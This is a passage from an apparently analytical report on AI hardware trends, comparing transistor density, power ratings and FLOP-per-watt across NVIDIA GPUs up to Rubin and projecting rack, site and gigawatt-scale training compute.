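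Transistor density is a better measure, and its growth has slowed but not stopped. It grew by 33% a year from the C870 to the H100. If each of Rubin's two dies is as large as the H100's and holds half of Rubin's transistors, density has grown by about 20% a year since the H100. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap, the IRDS, projected that this kind of scaling would level off around 2028.

**Stacking and heat.** Manufacturers could also stack layers of logic, as they already stack memory. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left stacking out of their model, but they mention an analysis in which densities 20 to 100 times as high are achievable, depending on how well stacking works. Heat makes stacking difficult. With dies the size of the H100's, Rubin uses about 1.4 watts per square millimetre, compared with 0.86 for the H100. Two layers of the same circuits would produce about 2.8 watts per square millimetre,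 and the lower layer would be further from the coolant. Leaving out stacking could make the model too pessimistic, but the model also has no explicit limit on heat, so it could be too optimistic about how densely a chip can pack working transistors.

### Watts per chip

Power ratings grew by only 4.6% a year across all 102 GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, compared with 8.6% for each year's best chip. A standard plug-in card can draw up to about 300 watts, a limit that doesn't apply to recent flagships, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts.

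The next table divides dense peak throughput by rated power.

| Chip | Power | FP16 (trillion FLOP/s per watt) | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 W | 0.42 | – | – |
| A100 | 400 W | 0.78 | – | – |
| H100 | 700 W | 1.41 | 2.8 | – |
| B300 | 1,100 W | 2.05 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 1.74 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 throughput per watt grew by 55% a year on the best GPUs up to 2025. From the H100 to Rubin, it grew by only 5% a year, while FP8 throughput per watt grew by 28% a year. Rated power grew by 35% a year over the same period, which accounts for 85% of the growth in FP16 throughput on a log scale. Rated power is only a rough guide to the power used for FP16 work, since a chip may not need all of it.

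Physics still allows much more efficient chips. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whatever the technology. Rubin uses about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FP4 operation, 23 million times as much. Chips made of transistors can't get close to this minimum, because each operation involves many transistors and each transistor needs enough energy to switch reliably despite thermal noise. If we guess that a reliable switch takes 100 times the minimum and an operation takes 1,000 switches, Rubin uses about 230 times the practical minimum. Energy lost in wires would leave less room for improvement.

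In Epoch AI's set of 47 chips, FP32 efficiency doubled every three years. At that rate, a 230-fold improvement would take more than 20 years, so electricity supply is likely to slow progress before the energy limit of transistors does.

### Power for racks and sites

The GPUs in one Rubin rack can draw 166 kilowatts, not counting network switches and other processors. VRLA Tech lists 600 kilowatts for a Rubin Ultra rack. Racks like these need liquid cooling and different power supplies. ServeTheHome describes Rubin racks that run on 800 volts of direct current and use cooling water at 45°C, warm enough that many sites need no chillers. NVIDIA also smooths out the rapid power swings that training causes, and reports that this lowers peak power by 13%.

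NVIDIA now plans whole sites, and specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. Each GPU would draw 2.3 kilowatts at full power, leaving only 0.2 kilowatts for its share of everything else, so the GPUs in such a site presumably run below their maximum. But NVIDIA calculates the site's FP16 performance by multiplying the full peak of one chip by 40,000. A company that used this figure to plan a training run would overestimate the compute available.

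At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 72,000 Rubins that NVIDIA ships each month need 180 megawatts of new capacity, more than half of what the original Colossus used. This demand has changed what NVIDIA advertises. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company presents electricity as the scarce resource and claims that Rubin generates ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. For training, NVIDIA projects that a Rubin system needs a quarter as many GPUs as a GB200 system. Since each Rubin draws about 1.9 times as much power, training would take roughly half the energy.

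In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI expected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Rubin's figures fit the lower end of that range. One gigawatt supports 400,000 Rubins. Running at a quarter of their FP8 peak for 100 days, they would perform 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 16 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

A company could also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI estimated that a network of data centres across the United States could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts and support runs of up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if the connections between sites were fast enough. It expected that a developer could get even more power by paying for new power stations, but would have to plan them three to five years in advance.
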